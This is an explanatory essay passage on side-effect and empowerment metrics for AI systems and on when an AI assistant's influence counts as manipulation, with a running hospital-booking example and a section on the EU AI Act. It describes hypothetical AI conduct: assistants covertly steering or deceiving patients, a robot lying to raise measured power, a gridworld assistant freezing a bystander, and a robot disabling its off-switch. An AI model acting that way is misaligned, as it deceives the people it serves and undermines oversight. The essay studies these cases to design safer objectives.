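Reachability treats every state as equally worth reaching. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, ask instead how well an agent could still pursue a range of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions besides the one for its task. Let Q*ᵢ*(*a*) be the most reward of type *i* that the agent could collect after taking action *a*. Then:

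penalty for *a* = sum, over all *i*, of |Q*ᵢ*(*a*) − Q*ᵢ*(doing nothing)|

The agent's reward for an action is the task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. λ sets how cautious the agent should be. The scale is usually the sum of Q*ᵢ*(doing nothing), so the units of the extra rewards don't matter.

The extra rewards don't have to describe anything the designers care about. In simulated worlds with crates, vases and an off-switch, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated reward functions were enough to limit the damage an agent did. This is probably because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals also tends to stay able to pursue the right one.

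In the treatment example, suppose each reward function gives each treatment a random value between 0 and 1. The best of three treatments is then worth 3/4 on average, and the best of two is worth 2/3. Removing the option to wait therefore lowers the average value of the best available treatment by 1/12, or about 11%, while steering leaves it unchanged. This is the same calculation as Kreps's value of a menu, with random reward functions in place of future tastes, and it also doesn't account for persuasion that leads people to take a worse option.

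Relative reachability is a special case of this method, with one reward function for each state and a penalty only for decreases. Turner and colleagues also penalise increases. If the clinic added a fourth treatment, the best one would be worth 4/5 on average and the assistant would incur a penalty of 1/20. They had a good reason for this rule, since a robot about to be switched off could increase what it can achieve by disabling the switch. But that reason applies to the robot's own abilities, and it would be strange to penalise an assistant for giving patients another treatment.

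### Empowerment

A different approach measures how much difference a person's actions make. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single quantity that any animal or robot could usefully seek, whatever its body or task. They borrowed it from information theory, which engineers use to calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry.

The first ingredient is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that an outcome S reveals about the action A that led to it:

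I(A; S) = sum, over all *a* and *s*, of p(*a*) × p(*s* | *a*) × log₂[p(*s* | *a*) / p(*s*)]

Here p(*a*) is the probability of an action, p(*s* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given that action, and p(*s*) is the overall probability of the outcome. Empowerment is the channel capacity, the highest value that I(A; S) can take for any choice probabilities:

empowerment = max, over all p(*a*), of I(A; S)

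A patient could use the choice of treatment to send a message to someone who sees only which treatment the patient gets. Three treatments allow three distinct signals, so the capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Removing the option to wait leaves two signals, or 1 bit. Steering leaves the capacity at 1.58 bits, because capacity is the maximum over all possible patterns of choices, regardless of what patients actually choose. In their introduction to empowerment, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that it measures an agent's potential to change its future. They compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have even with no bottle to open.

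Empowerment can fall even when every outcome remains possible. If the clinic assigned treatments at random, a patient would still have a one in three chance of each, but their request would make no difference, so their empowerment would be 0 bits.

Empowerment can be high even when people cannot get anything they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In one version, a robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven unrelated switches. The person has eight choices at each step, flipping one switch or none, so their empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. In the other version, the robot freezes the switches and the person can attain any of the goals, but their empowerment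 is only 3.70 bits. Similarly, an assistant that maximised patients' empowerment might stop booking check-ups and instead offer patients thousands of colour schemes for the booking page.

The original definition of empowerment also counts only the effects that an agent can perceive. If patients who ask to wait receive a false confirmation, their request still changes the message on the screen, so their empowerment would seem intact until they noticed that no check-up was coming.

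### What people could do and what they actually do

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) gave an early warning that people could lose options in practice without anyone blocking them. They simulated a person choosing repeatedly among four actions with the same long-run reward. When the value the person placed on each action drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four about equally often over 10,000 steps. They then added an AI system that recommended the action it expected the person to value most and slightly raised that action's value. The AI's influence was only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but one action came to dominate the person's choices.

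The influence mattered more than this ratio suggests, because pushes in one direction add up while random ones largely cancel out. Over 10,000 steps, random pushes of size 1 typically leave a net movement of about 100, while steady pushes of 0.005 add up to 50. The result also depends on feedback the researchers built in, since the AI system raised the value of whatever it recommended and then had more reason to recommend it again. When the system could see only the person's initial values, the effect was weaker but didn't disappear.

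Mitelut and colleagues call this a loss of options, but it is steering by the definitions used so far, because the person could still take any of the four actions. Empowerment stays at 2 bits if each action has a recognisable result.

*Effective empowerment* does fall in such a case. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens later, given how the person actually behaves. The formula is the same as for empowerment but without the maximum. When every choice surely brings its outcome, it reduces to the entropy of the choices, a measure of how hard they are to predict:

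effective empowerment = sum, over all options, of p × log₂(1/p)

With the even presentation, effective empowerment is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49 bits. It falls to 0.88 bits under steering and 0.95 bits under removal, so steering is slightly worse by this measure. Steering leaves three treatments available, but 80% of patients choose the same one, which makes their choices easier to predict than under removal, where patients split 62.5% to 37.5% between two treatments. Weak steering would reverse the ranking. If the shares moved only to 52, 29 and 19%, effective empowerment would still be 1.46 bits.

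However, choices also become easier to predict when people learn which option is best. Suppose a reliable trial shows that medication is much better than the alternatives, and 95% of patients now choose it, with the rest split equally between surgery and waiting. Effective empowerment drops to 0.34 bits, a far bigger fall than under steering or removal, even though the only change is that patients got good information. But a hospital that misled patients into choosing the three treatments in equal numbers would raise effective empowerment to 1.58 bits.

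Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generalize the objection. Once we know someone's goal, and that they always take the best action for it, their actions give us no new information. A patient who is certain to choose surgery therefore has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, with or without the assistant. The 1.49 bits measure how much patients differ from one another, so we can infer little from them about any one patient's control.

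They propose measuring how much the result reveals about what the person wanted, which they call *goal revelation*. It can never exceed effective empowerment. Suppose patients want the same treatments as before, but the assistant leads 15 of the 30 who want medication and 15 of the 20 who want to wait into surgery. Goal revelation falls from 1.49 to 0.42 bits. If the option to wait is removed instead, and the patients who wanted it go to the other two treatments in the usual proportions, goal revelation falls only to 0.76 bits.

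Goal revelation seems closer to what matters, but it still doesn't measure success. An assistant could book medication for everyone who wants surgery, check-ups for everyone who wants medication, and surgery for everyone who wants to wait. Every patient would get the wrong treatment, but goal revelation would stay at 1.49 bits because each treatment would still reveal exactly what the patient wanted.

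### Bystanders in a gridworld

Yang and colleagues used effective empowerment to study how an assistant affects people it isn't trying to help. Their simulated world is a five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, and when one of them gets there, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained the assistant to help the user either by maximising the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

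The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

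The assistant's objective made little difference when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but a large difference when it could do more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. When calculating the user's empowerment, the other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had already accounted for the movements and had less reason to stop them.

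The assistant also hindered the bystander less directly. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and, because it couldn't pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. Whether the assistant reduced the bystander's options in this second case depends on the baseline. It took nothing away compared with doing nothing, but an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander.

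Training the assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the reward the user collected.

Yang and colleagues argue that reachability can miss losses like these, because a state may remain accessible only through the actions of others. Their experiment is good evidence that an assistant can obstruct people without aiming to. It doesn't test steering, though, because the user and the bystander followed fixed path-planning programs and the assistant had no way to persuade them.

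### Power as the chance of attaining possible goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham wanted a measure that included both people's goals and their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, begin with C, a person's capability to attain a particular goal. C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise, it is a discount factor times the average value of C in whatever state comes next, or 0 if nothing comes next. C is therefore the chance that someone pursuing the goal would attain it, with a reduction for delay. A person's power, in bits, combines these chances over every goal they might have:

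I = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

If a person can attain any of *k* goals for certain and without delay, *I* is log₂ *k*, so the metric again amounts to counting options. When some goals are uncertain, *C* plays much the same role as Côté's grades. If the exponent ζ (zeta) were 1, *I* would be the logarithm of his graded total.

Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. They explain why in an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For example, one person might have a choice between two certain outcomes, and another a choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own. With ζ = 1, both sums equal 2. With ζ = 2, the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has log₂(4 × 1/4), or 0 bits.

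Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for reasons of symmetry. A patient who can have any of three treatments for certain has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of power. If the clinic drew lots, the patient would have log₂(3 × (1/3)²) = −1.58 bits. They see this as the case where nature has all the power and the person has none, so it should be as far below zero as full control is above it. But this also implies that a patient who is certain to get surgery whatever they ask for, at 0 bits, has more power than one with an equal chance of all three treatments, and patients might not agree.

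Squaring the chances also makes a severe obstacle count almost as much as removal. Three goals with C = 0.9 give log₂(3 × 0.81), or 1.28 bits. If C for one goal drops to 0.1, power falls to log₂(0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01), or 0.70 bits, which is the same to two decimal places as if C had dropped to 0. A clinic therefore couldn't improve its score much by leaving patients a token chance of booking a check-up.

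The metric also separates two cases that Côté's total did not distinguish. If the option to wait is removed, a patient has 1 bit of power left. If a third of all requests are lost, whatever the treatment, the patient has log₂(3 × 4/9), or 0.42 bits.

### Persuasion and the power metric

Heitzig and Potham deliberately left a person's actual goal out of their formula because people's goals change and are hard to infer. As a result, persuasion can change what people want without changing their power as the formula measures it.

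Suppose the assistant talks to the 20 patients who want to wait and persuades 15 of them to want surgery instead. For each treatment, C is the chance that a patient would get it if they wanted it. Anyone who wanted to wait would still get check-ups, so C for waiting stays at 1, as it does for surgery and medication. Power therefore stays at log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, whether the assistant changed the patients' goals with good evidence or with lies.

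The result is different if the patients' goals stay the same and the assistant only changes what they do. Suppose half the patients who want medication have surgery instead, and so do three quarters of those who want to wait. The shares are again 80, 15 and 5%, but the values of C are now 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and power falls to log₂(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.39 bits, well below the 1 bit left by removal.

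| Measure | Even presentation | Steering | Removal of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reachability loss | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average attainable utility loss | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 1.49 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Power, if steering changes goals | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Power, if goals stay the same | 1.58 bits | 0.39 bits | 1 bit |

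The power metric can rate steering as harmless or as worse than removing options, depending on whether the patients still want what they wanted before. Côté's measure had the same problem.

C also depends heavily on how the designer describes the goals. If the goals are health outcomes, such as recovering without an operation, an assistant that misleads a patient about the treatments may cause them to choose one that doesn't serve their goal, which lowers C. Good advice would raise it. Describing goals this way therefore makes the metric partly sensitive to whether advice is honest, provided the assistant's model of human behaviour includes what people believe. But it doesn't help if the assistant changes which health outcomes the patient cares about.

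Heitzig and Potham mention a possible variant that weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it. This would make the metric more relevant to actual patients, but it would also let an assistant shrink the measured loss by changing what patients want. With the original shares, removing the option to wait lowers the weighted sum from 1 to 0.8, a loss of 0.32 bits. If the assistant first persuades most of these patients to want surgery, so that only 5% still want to wait, the same removal lowers the metric by only 0.07 bits. This is Berlin's problem of the prisoner who stops wanting to leave, and the unweighted sum avoids it.

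### When fewer options or false beliefs raise power

Because the metric accounts for people's mistakes, a shorter menu can give them more power. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses from a menu of *k* options but sometimes picks the wrong one. Suppose they are nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative. Their chance of getting it is then 9 / (9 + *k* − 1), which falls as the menu grows. With ζ = 2, a menu of 20 options gives them 1.05 bits of power and a menu of eight gives them 1.34, the maximum. An assistant maximising this person's power would therefore remove 12 of the 20 options, whereas one maximising their empowerment, which assumes no mistakes, would keep them all.

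This is similar to Côté's example of Willy, who became freer when a tempting option disappeared. But the gain is spread over everyone's possible goals, and someone who wanted one of the 12 missing options can no longer have it. The formula weights all goals equally, so it offers no reason to keep an option that only a few people want but badly need.

Asking for confirmation can also raise a person's power. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who wants a robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person's chance of getting what they want, discounted by 1% for each step of delay, is 0.89. If the robot asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers don't match, the chance rises to 0.964. Asking twice lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of preventing more mistakes. This is an argument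 for some of the warnings in hospital software, at least where mistakes are common and the delay is harmless.

More worryingly, deceiving people can also increase their power. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make everyone less likely to attain their goals. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a shared road only if they expected the other to help. A robot could falsely tell each of them that the other had already agreed. They would then repair the road together, and the robot would have increased their power by lying.

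Heitzig and Potham present this as a likely consequence of their metric but haven't tested it. They suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about one another's behaviour differ from its own predictions, which would give it an incentive to share its information. But the penalty would cover only those beliefs, so it wouldn't stop an assistant from misleading a patient about the risks of surgery.

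## When is changing the odds manipulation?

When an assistant steers a patient, what the patient loses depends on how the assistant changed their mind, and measures of options and success don't capture this. Philosophers have long debated which ways of changing a person's mind are manipulative. In the 1980s, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a useful starting point by contrasting manipulation with coercion. According to Raz, manipulation doesn't interfere with a person's options as coercion does, but it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) still quotes this line in its March 2026 revision.

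If Raz is right, a company can't answer a charge of manipulation by showing that every option stayed open, because that shows only that it didn't coerce anyone. An assistant that moves the treatment shares from 50, 30 and 20% to 80, 15 and 5% might do it by giving sound evidence, lying or frightening people. All three treatments remain available in each case, so we can't tell from that whether the assistant manipulated anyone.

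The philosopher Sarah Buss draws a different lesson from the fact that manipulators usually rely on their victims to make a choice. She argues that people who still make their own choices haven't lost their autonomy, which is roughly their capacity to govern their own lives. She adds that much manipulation is benign, and that courtship often involves a good deal of it. However, a person can make their own choice and still fail to get what they wanted from it. If the assistant misleads a patient about recovery times, the patient may choose surgery because they want the quickest recovery, and then recover slowly. It seems reasonable to call that a loss of autonomy, even though the patient made the decision.

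### Manipulating people by limiting their options

Some manipulators do change people's options, which complicates Raz's contrast. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist can tell he is pretending, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request.

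The man seems to have manipulated both of them. He gave the officer a false belief, which fits Raz's account. But the psychiatrist reasoned well, and he got what he wanted from her by leaving her no other permitted choice. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, would rather call this "maneuvering". He compares maneuvering to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse.

An AI system could manoeuvre a doctor in the same way. If a hospital requires a surgical referral whenever a patient reports severe pain, an assistant could word its questions so that more patients report severe pain. The doctor would have to refer them, whatever she thought of the answers.

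It isn't always clear whether someone is acting on a person's mind or on their situation. A man who threatens to end a friendship unless his friend gives way changes the friend's situation, since the friend can no longer both refuse and keep the friendship. But this is emotional blackmail, which most people would call manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago only moves a handkerchief, but he does it so that Othello will draw the wrong conclusion.

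Raz's contrast therefore holds only in part, because manipulators can work by taking options away. But they don't need to, so the fact that every option stayed open doesn't rule out manipulation.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

One common definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, fits this definition: a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink. But few real influences bypass reasoning so completely, and even the victim of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do.

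Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum use a looser version, in which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers many online techniques but leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. A definition that counted every non-rational influence would cover nagging and peer pressure, but it would also cover dressing smartly for a job interview.

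Another approach treats manipulation as trickery, which is broader than lying. Noggle describes beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. Ideally, people believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, most want to do what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. Manipulators try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. They can do this with true statements, for example by drawing attention to irrelevant facts.

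Philosophers disagree about whether manipulators must be trying to induce what they themselves regard as a mistake or what really is one. An assistant that relays a flawed study it has no reason to doubt isn't manipulating anyone by the first standard, but it might be by the second. The first standard is hard to apply to AI systems, since it is unclear what they regard as a mistake.

Nagging and peer pressure don't seem to involve trickery, so some philosophers treat pressure as a form of manipulation too. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best choice but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but far from impossible, so this falls short of coercion.

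Calling manipulation "trickery or pressure" covers most cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, suggests that both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if people act against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. On this view, the patient thinks it would be better to refuse the drug but takes it anyway.

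The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim about pressure may not convince everyone. The patient might sensibly decide that a good relationship with the doctor is worth more than a slightly better treatment. In that case, the doctor has applied pressure without causing a mistake. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition of manipulation will work. He thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many of manipulation's typical features they have, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses or being hard to see through.

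### Four ways to promote surgery

To compare the definitions, suppose the assistant wants more patients to choose surgery and can do one of four things. It can mention a true and relevant advantage of surgery. It can preselect surgery on the booking form, where patients can change the selection with a single tap. It can exploit a bias by telling patients that 90% survive the operation but not that 10% die, since some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear the first figure than if they hear the second. Or it can describe surgery and medication without mentioning waiting, although anyone who asks to wait can still do so.

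| What the assistant does | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Induces a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a true reason | No | No | No | No |
| Preselects surgery | Probably not | Depends | No | Depends |
| Quotes only the survival rate | Yes | Probably | No | Probably |
| Leaves out waiting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The default is hard to classify because it can work in several ways. Patients can see the preselected box, so the influence isn't well hidden. If they take it for medical advice when the hospital chose it to fill its operating theatres, they have been tricked. Others may prefer medication but never get round to changing the box, which is also a mistake. But a patient who has no preference and accepts the default to save time hasn't made a mistake.

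Quoting only the survival rate looks like trickery, but the mistake is hard to identify because the survival rate and the death rate give the same information. If a patient would accept surgery after hearing one and refuse it after hearing the other, at least one of those choices seems mistaken, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Giving both figures would help, although the assistant would still have to put one of them first.

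The clearest case of manipulation is leaving out the option to wait. Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation, and gives the example of charity collectors who don't mention that most of the money goes on salaries and other overheads. Every answer leaves something out, and he admits there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant. But 20% of patients chose to wait when the assistant presented the options evenly, which is good evidence that waiting was relevant to them.

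None of these acts involves pressure. The assistant would be pressuring the patient if it asked five times whether they were sure about refusing surgery, or said how disappointed the surgeon would be. Either would still leave every option open.

### Are nudges manipulative?

Defaults and selective framing are familiar kinds of nudge. In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Hausman and Welch object to nudges that exploit flaws in people's decision-making. They accept that such nudges leave people's options almost unaffected. But they think these nudges reduce people's control over how they evaluate those options, so the choice partly reflects the designer's tactics. The objection holds even when the nudge benefits the person, but it doesn't apply to rational persuasion.

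Sunstein's main reply is that nudges are unavoidable because people always choose within some choice architecture, so it is pointless to object to nudging in general (as explained in Koralus, 2025, *The philosophic turn for AI agents*). An assistant, for example, has to mention one of the treatments first. Sunstein also thinks that concern for people's welfare or autonomy can make some nudges obligatory.

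The argument from inevitability is weaker than it looks. The Stanford entry imagines a man on a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door, so that the rival will be late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping someone on purpose. Similarly, an assistant that lists treatments has to put one first, but it doesn't have to be the one that makes the most money. The assistant could even shuffle the order for each patient, so that no treatment has an advantage overall.

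Koralus adds that people make many choices in much the same way however a designer words them, and cites an analysis that corrected for the tendency to publish positive results and found no evidence that nudges work. But he accepts that some defaults are unavoidable, because people don't have time to make every decision actively.

Sunstein rejects nudges with illicit ends, such as keeping a government in power, and says officials should be transparent and avoid manipulation. Koralus concludes, fairly, that the form of a nudge can't make it acceptable, so each one needs its own justification.

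Two other philosophers have proposed ways to tell which nudges are acceptable. Yashar Saghai, in *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), requires that people can easily resist the influence. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from going along with it, and the situation must not make either difficult. Luc Bovens, in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), asks whether a watchful person could recognise each nudge. He doesn't think a general announcement is enough, because a government could announce that it uses subliminal messages and viewers still couldn't spot any particular one.

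The preselected box passes both tests if it is easy to see and change. Quoting only the survival rate is borderline, because an attentive patient could work out the death rate but many wouldn't think to. Leaving out the option to wait fails for anyone who doesn't already know about it, since nothing on the screen shows that an option is missing. Anyone who does know about it can easily resist by asking for it.

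We can't tell just from what people did whether they could have resisted an influence. In the experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, telling people about a default didn't stop it from working. This might mean they couldn't easily resist it, or they didn't mind it. A better test would include only people who wanted something other than the default, and measure how many of them got it.

Even a nudge that fails these tests might be justified. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical case in which a man manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution not to go back to an abusive partner. His action seems right on balance, but helping her without manipulation would have been better. Many philosophers treat manipulation as a wrong that stronger reasons can outweigh. If surgery is best for a patient, that is a reason to steer them toward it, but a better reason to explain why. Some critics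 of nudging would even prefer an open restriction.

### Hypernudges

The arguments about nudges mostly concern fixed designs, such as a cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne for every customer. In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for systems that use data to personalise the choices each person sees. A hypernudge keeps adjusting those choices in response to the person's behaviour and to patterns across the whole population. It also sends data back to the designer, who can use it for other purposes.

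Personalisation can make steering more powerful. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients would choose surgery anyway. Another 15 would choose it only after reading about surgeons' success rates, and a different 15 only after reading about how the condition can get worse. Showing every patient the same message raises the share choosing surgery to 65%. A system that learns which message persuades each patient can raise it to 80%, the same as the steering in the running example.

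A hypernudge can also be harder to resist. A patient can learn to check for preselected boxes, but a system that detects this can switch to another technique. Saghai's and Bovens's tests may therefore give different results for the same system from one week to the next.

Personalisation does have advantages. Koralus cites research in which warning labels for sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control. The labels had a stronger effect on people who disliked them and didn't need the help. Sunstein suggests that AI could direct each nudge to the people who would benefit from it.

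Koralus thinks this would threaten autonomy. If everyone receives different nudges, people have no shared experience to discuss or complain about, so they find it harder to hold the designers to account. A general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would do little to help, because most people would dismiss it as they do cookie banners. This is a practical version of Bovens's objection to general announcements.

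Koralus also worries about how much of life AI could mediate. People learn what they value partly by making decisions, and notice that circumstances have changed partly by trying things. An assistant that ranks the alternatives for them gives them fewer chances to do either. His example is the automatic pension plan, which may suit most employees today but leave them less able to notice when it no longer does. An AI assistant could have the same effect on decisions in almost every area of life, including whether to keep using it.

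Koralus doesn't test this prediction, and it is most convincing for assistants under central control. People might choose an assistant that nudges them toward goals they have set, much as some choose to save part of a future pay rise. Koralus accepts that people will need help with complicated decisions, and he would like AI systems to provide it by asking questions that help users examine their own views.

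### When the influencer is a machine

A machine can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, whereas a human manipulator usually has a purpose. Suppose a hospital lets an algorithm try thousands of messages and keep whichever lead to the most surgery bookings. It may settle on messages that frighten people because they work. If a doctor had chosen the same messages for the same reason, we would call it manipulation.

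Some philosophers would say manipulation requires an intention, so the algorithm only does something similar. Others drop or weaken the requirement. Marcia Baron thinks people can manipulate through recklessness, if they want a certain result and don't care how they get it. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence without concern for whether it reveals good reasons, which fits the algorithm quite well. One could also blame the designer for not taking enough care. The choice between these views makes little difference to the patients, except that it affects whom they can hold responsible.

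*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates four questions that definitions of manipulation often combine: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence is harmful.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If the hospital rewards the assistant for each surgery booking, the diagram would show a path from the assistant's message to the patient's preferences, and from there to the reward. But the assistant might never learn to exploit this path. It might also manipulate people without an incentive, by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

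Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate systematic manipulation from accidents. They say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. One possible test is to change which messages lead to bookings and see whether the assistant changes its messages to match. More direct tests require knowing the system's predictions and objectives, which are often hard to extract from a language model.

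Asking patients whether they noticed the influence is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they may misunderstand how the system works and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Even the system's designers may not know which strategies it has learned.

To measure harm, researchers have to compare what happened with a baseline of what would have happened otherwise. Choosing that baseline is also a problem when measuring side effects. A change in a patient's preferences is not necessarily harmful, because preferences change naturally and often for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but this is difficult.

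They don't settle on a single definition, but their four questions are useful because they call for different remedies. A designer who can't tell whether an assistant is manipulating anyone may still be able to remove its incentive to manipulate.

### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove this incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy for deliberate influence to do harm there. People's preferences are a good example. Their method rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except for effects that pass through the delicate part:

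score of an action = reward the action would bring if preferences developed as they would have under a default action

As an invented example, suppose the assistant earns a point for each completed surgery booking. Half of patients want surgery, but the form is so hard to use that only 80% of those who want it finish booking. The assistant can either simplify the form or send frightening messages that raise the share of patients who want surgery from 50% to 80%.

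| Action | Want surgery | Finish the form | Bookings | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Simplify the form | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Frighten patients | 80% | 80% | 64% | 40 |

An assistant that maximises bookings will frighten patients into wanting surgery. This doesn't raise the path-specific score, because the calculation holds the share of patients who want surgery at 50%. The assistant can raise that score by simplifying the form.

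The assistant may still change people's preferences. Suppose the simpler form makes surgery seem routine, so that 60% of patients now want it. The score for simplifying the form is still 50, so the assistant has no reason to seek or avoid this effect. By contrast, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation penalise a system for certain changes that it causes.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning accidental effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. Stability seems less likely for an anxious patient who relies on a single assistant. The method also needs a good causal model, since experiments alone can't reveal these path-specific effects over more than one step.

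The method has another drawback for an assistant that gives advice. If preferences are delicate, the assistant gets no reward for changing them, whether it uses fear or a true reason. This removes its incentive to manipulate patients, but also its incentive to inform them, unless the designer rewards informing them separately.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union bans some manipulative AI under Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the article in July 2026 to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but it left point (a) unchanged (Council of the European Union, 2026).

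The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which appeared in February 2025 and aren't binding, divide the test in point (a) into four conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
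4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission says that the ban doesn't require a human to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. The ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from user feedback. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

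A company can't defend itself by showing that the person's options stayed open, because that isn't part of the test. Options matter only because, according to the guidelines, a person must know the relevant information, including the available options, to make an informed decision. An assistant that never mentions waiting could therefore impair a patient's decision even though the patient can still wait.

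Of the four ways to promote surgery, giving a true reason is ordinary persuasion, and an obvious default is unlikely to break the rule by itself. Quoting only the survival rate is riskier, because the guidelines say that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases. They also note that under EU consumer law even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions. Leaving out the option of waiting seems riskier still, because the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content.

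The patient must also suffer significant harm, or be likely to. An unnecessary operation could easily qualify, because long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant under the guidelines. But the guidelines allow a chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the discomfort is temporary and the users' health improves. Hausman and Welch's objection would still apply to that chatbot. Manipulation that causes less harm may also break consumer law, which has no such threshold.

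An assistant that openly stops booking check-ups doesn't use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, so Article 5(1)(a) wouldn't apply, even if some of the patients who wanted to wait came to serious harm.

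## Can removing an option respect people more than steering them?

When a hospital announces that its assistant no longer books check-ups, patients know that the option is gone. They can weigh the remaining treatments as clearly as before, ask for the hospital's reasons, complain, or go to another clinic. A patient the assistant has quietly steered into surgery may not realise there is anything to complain about. Openly removing an option might therefore respect people more than steering them does, even though it leaves them with fewer options.

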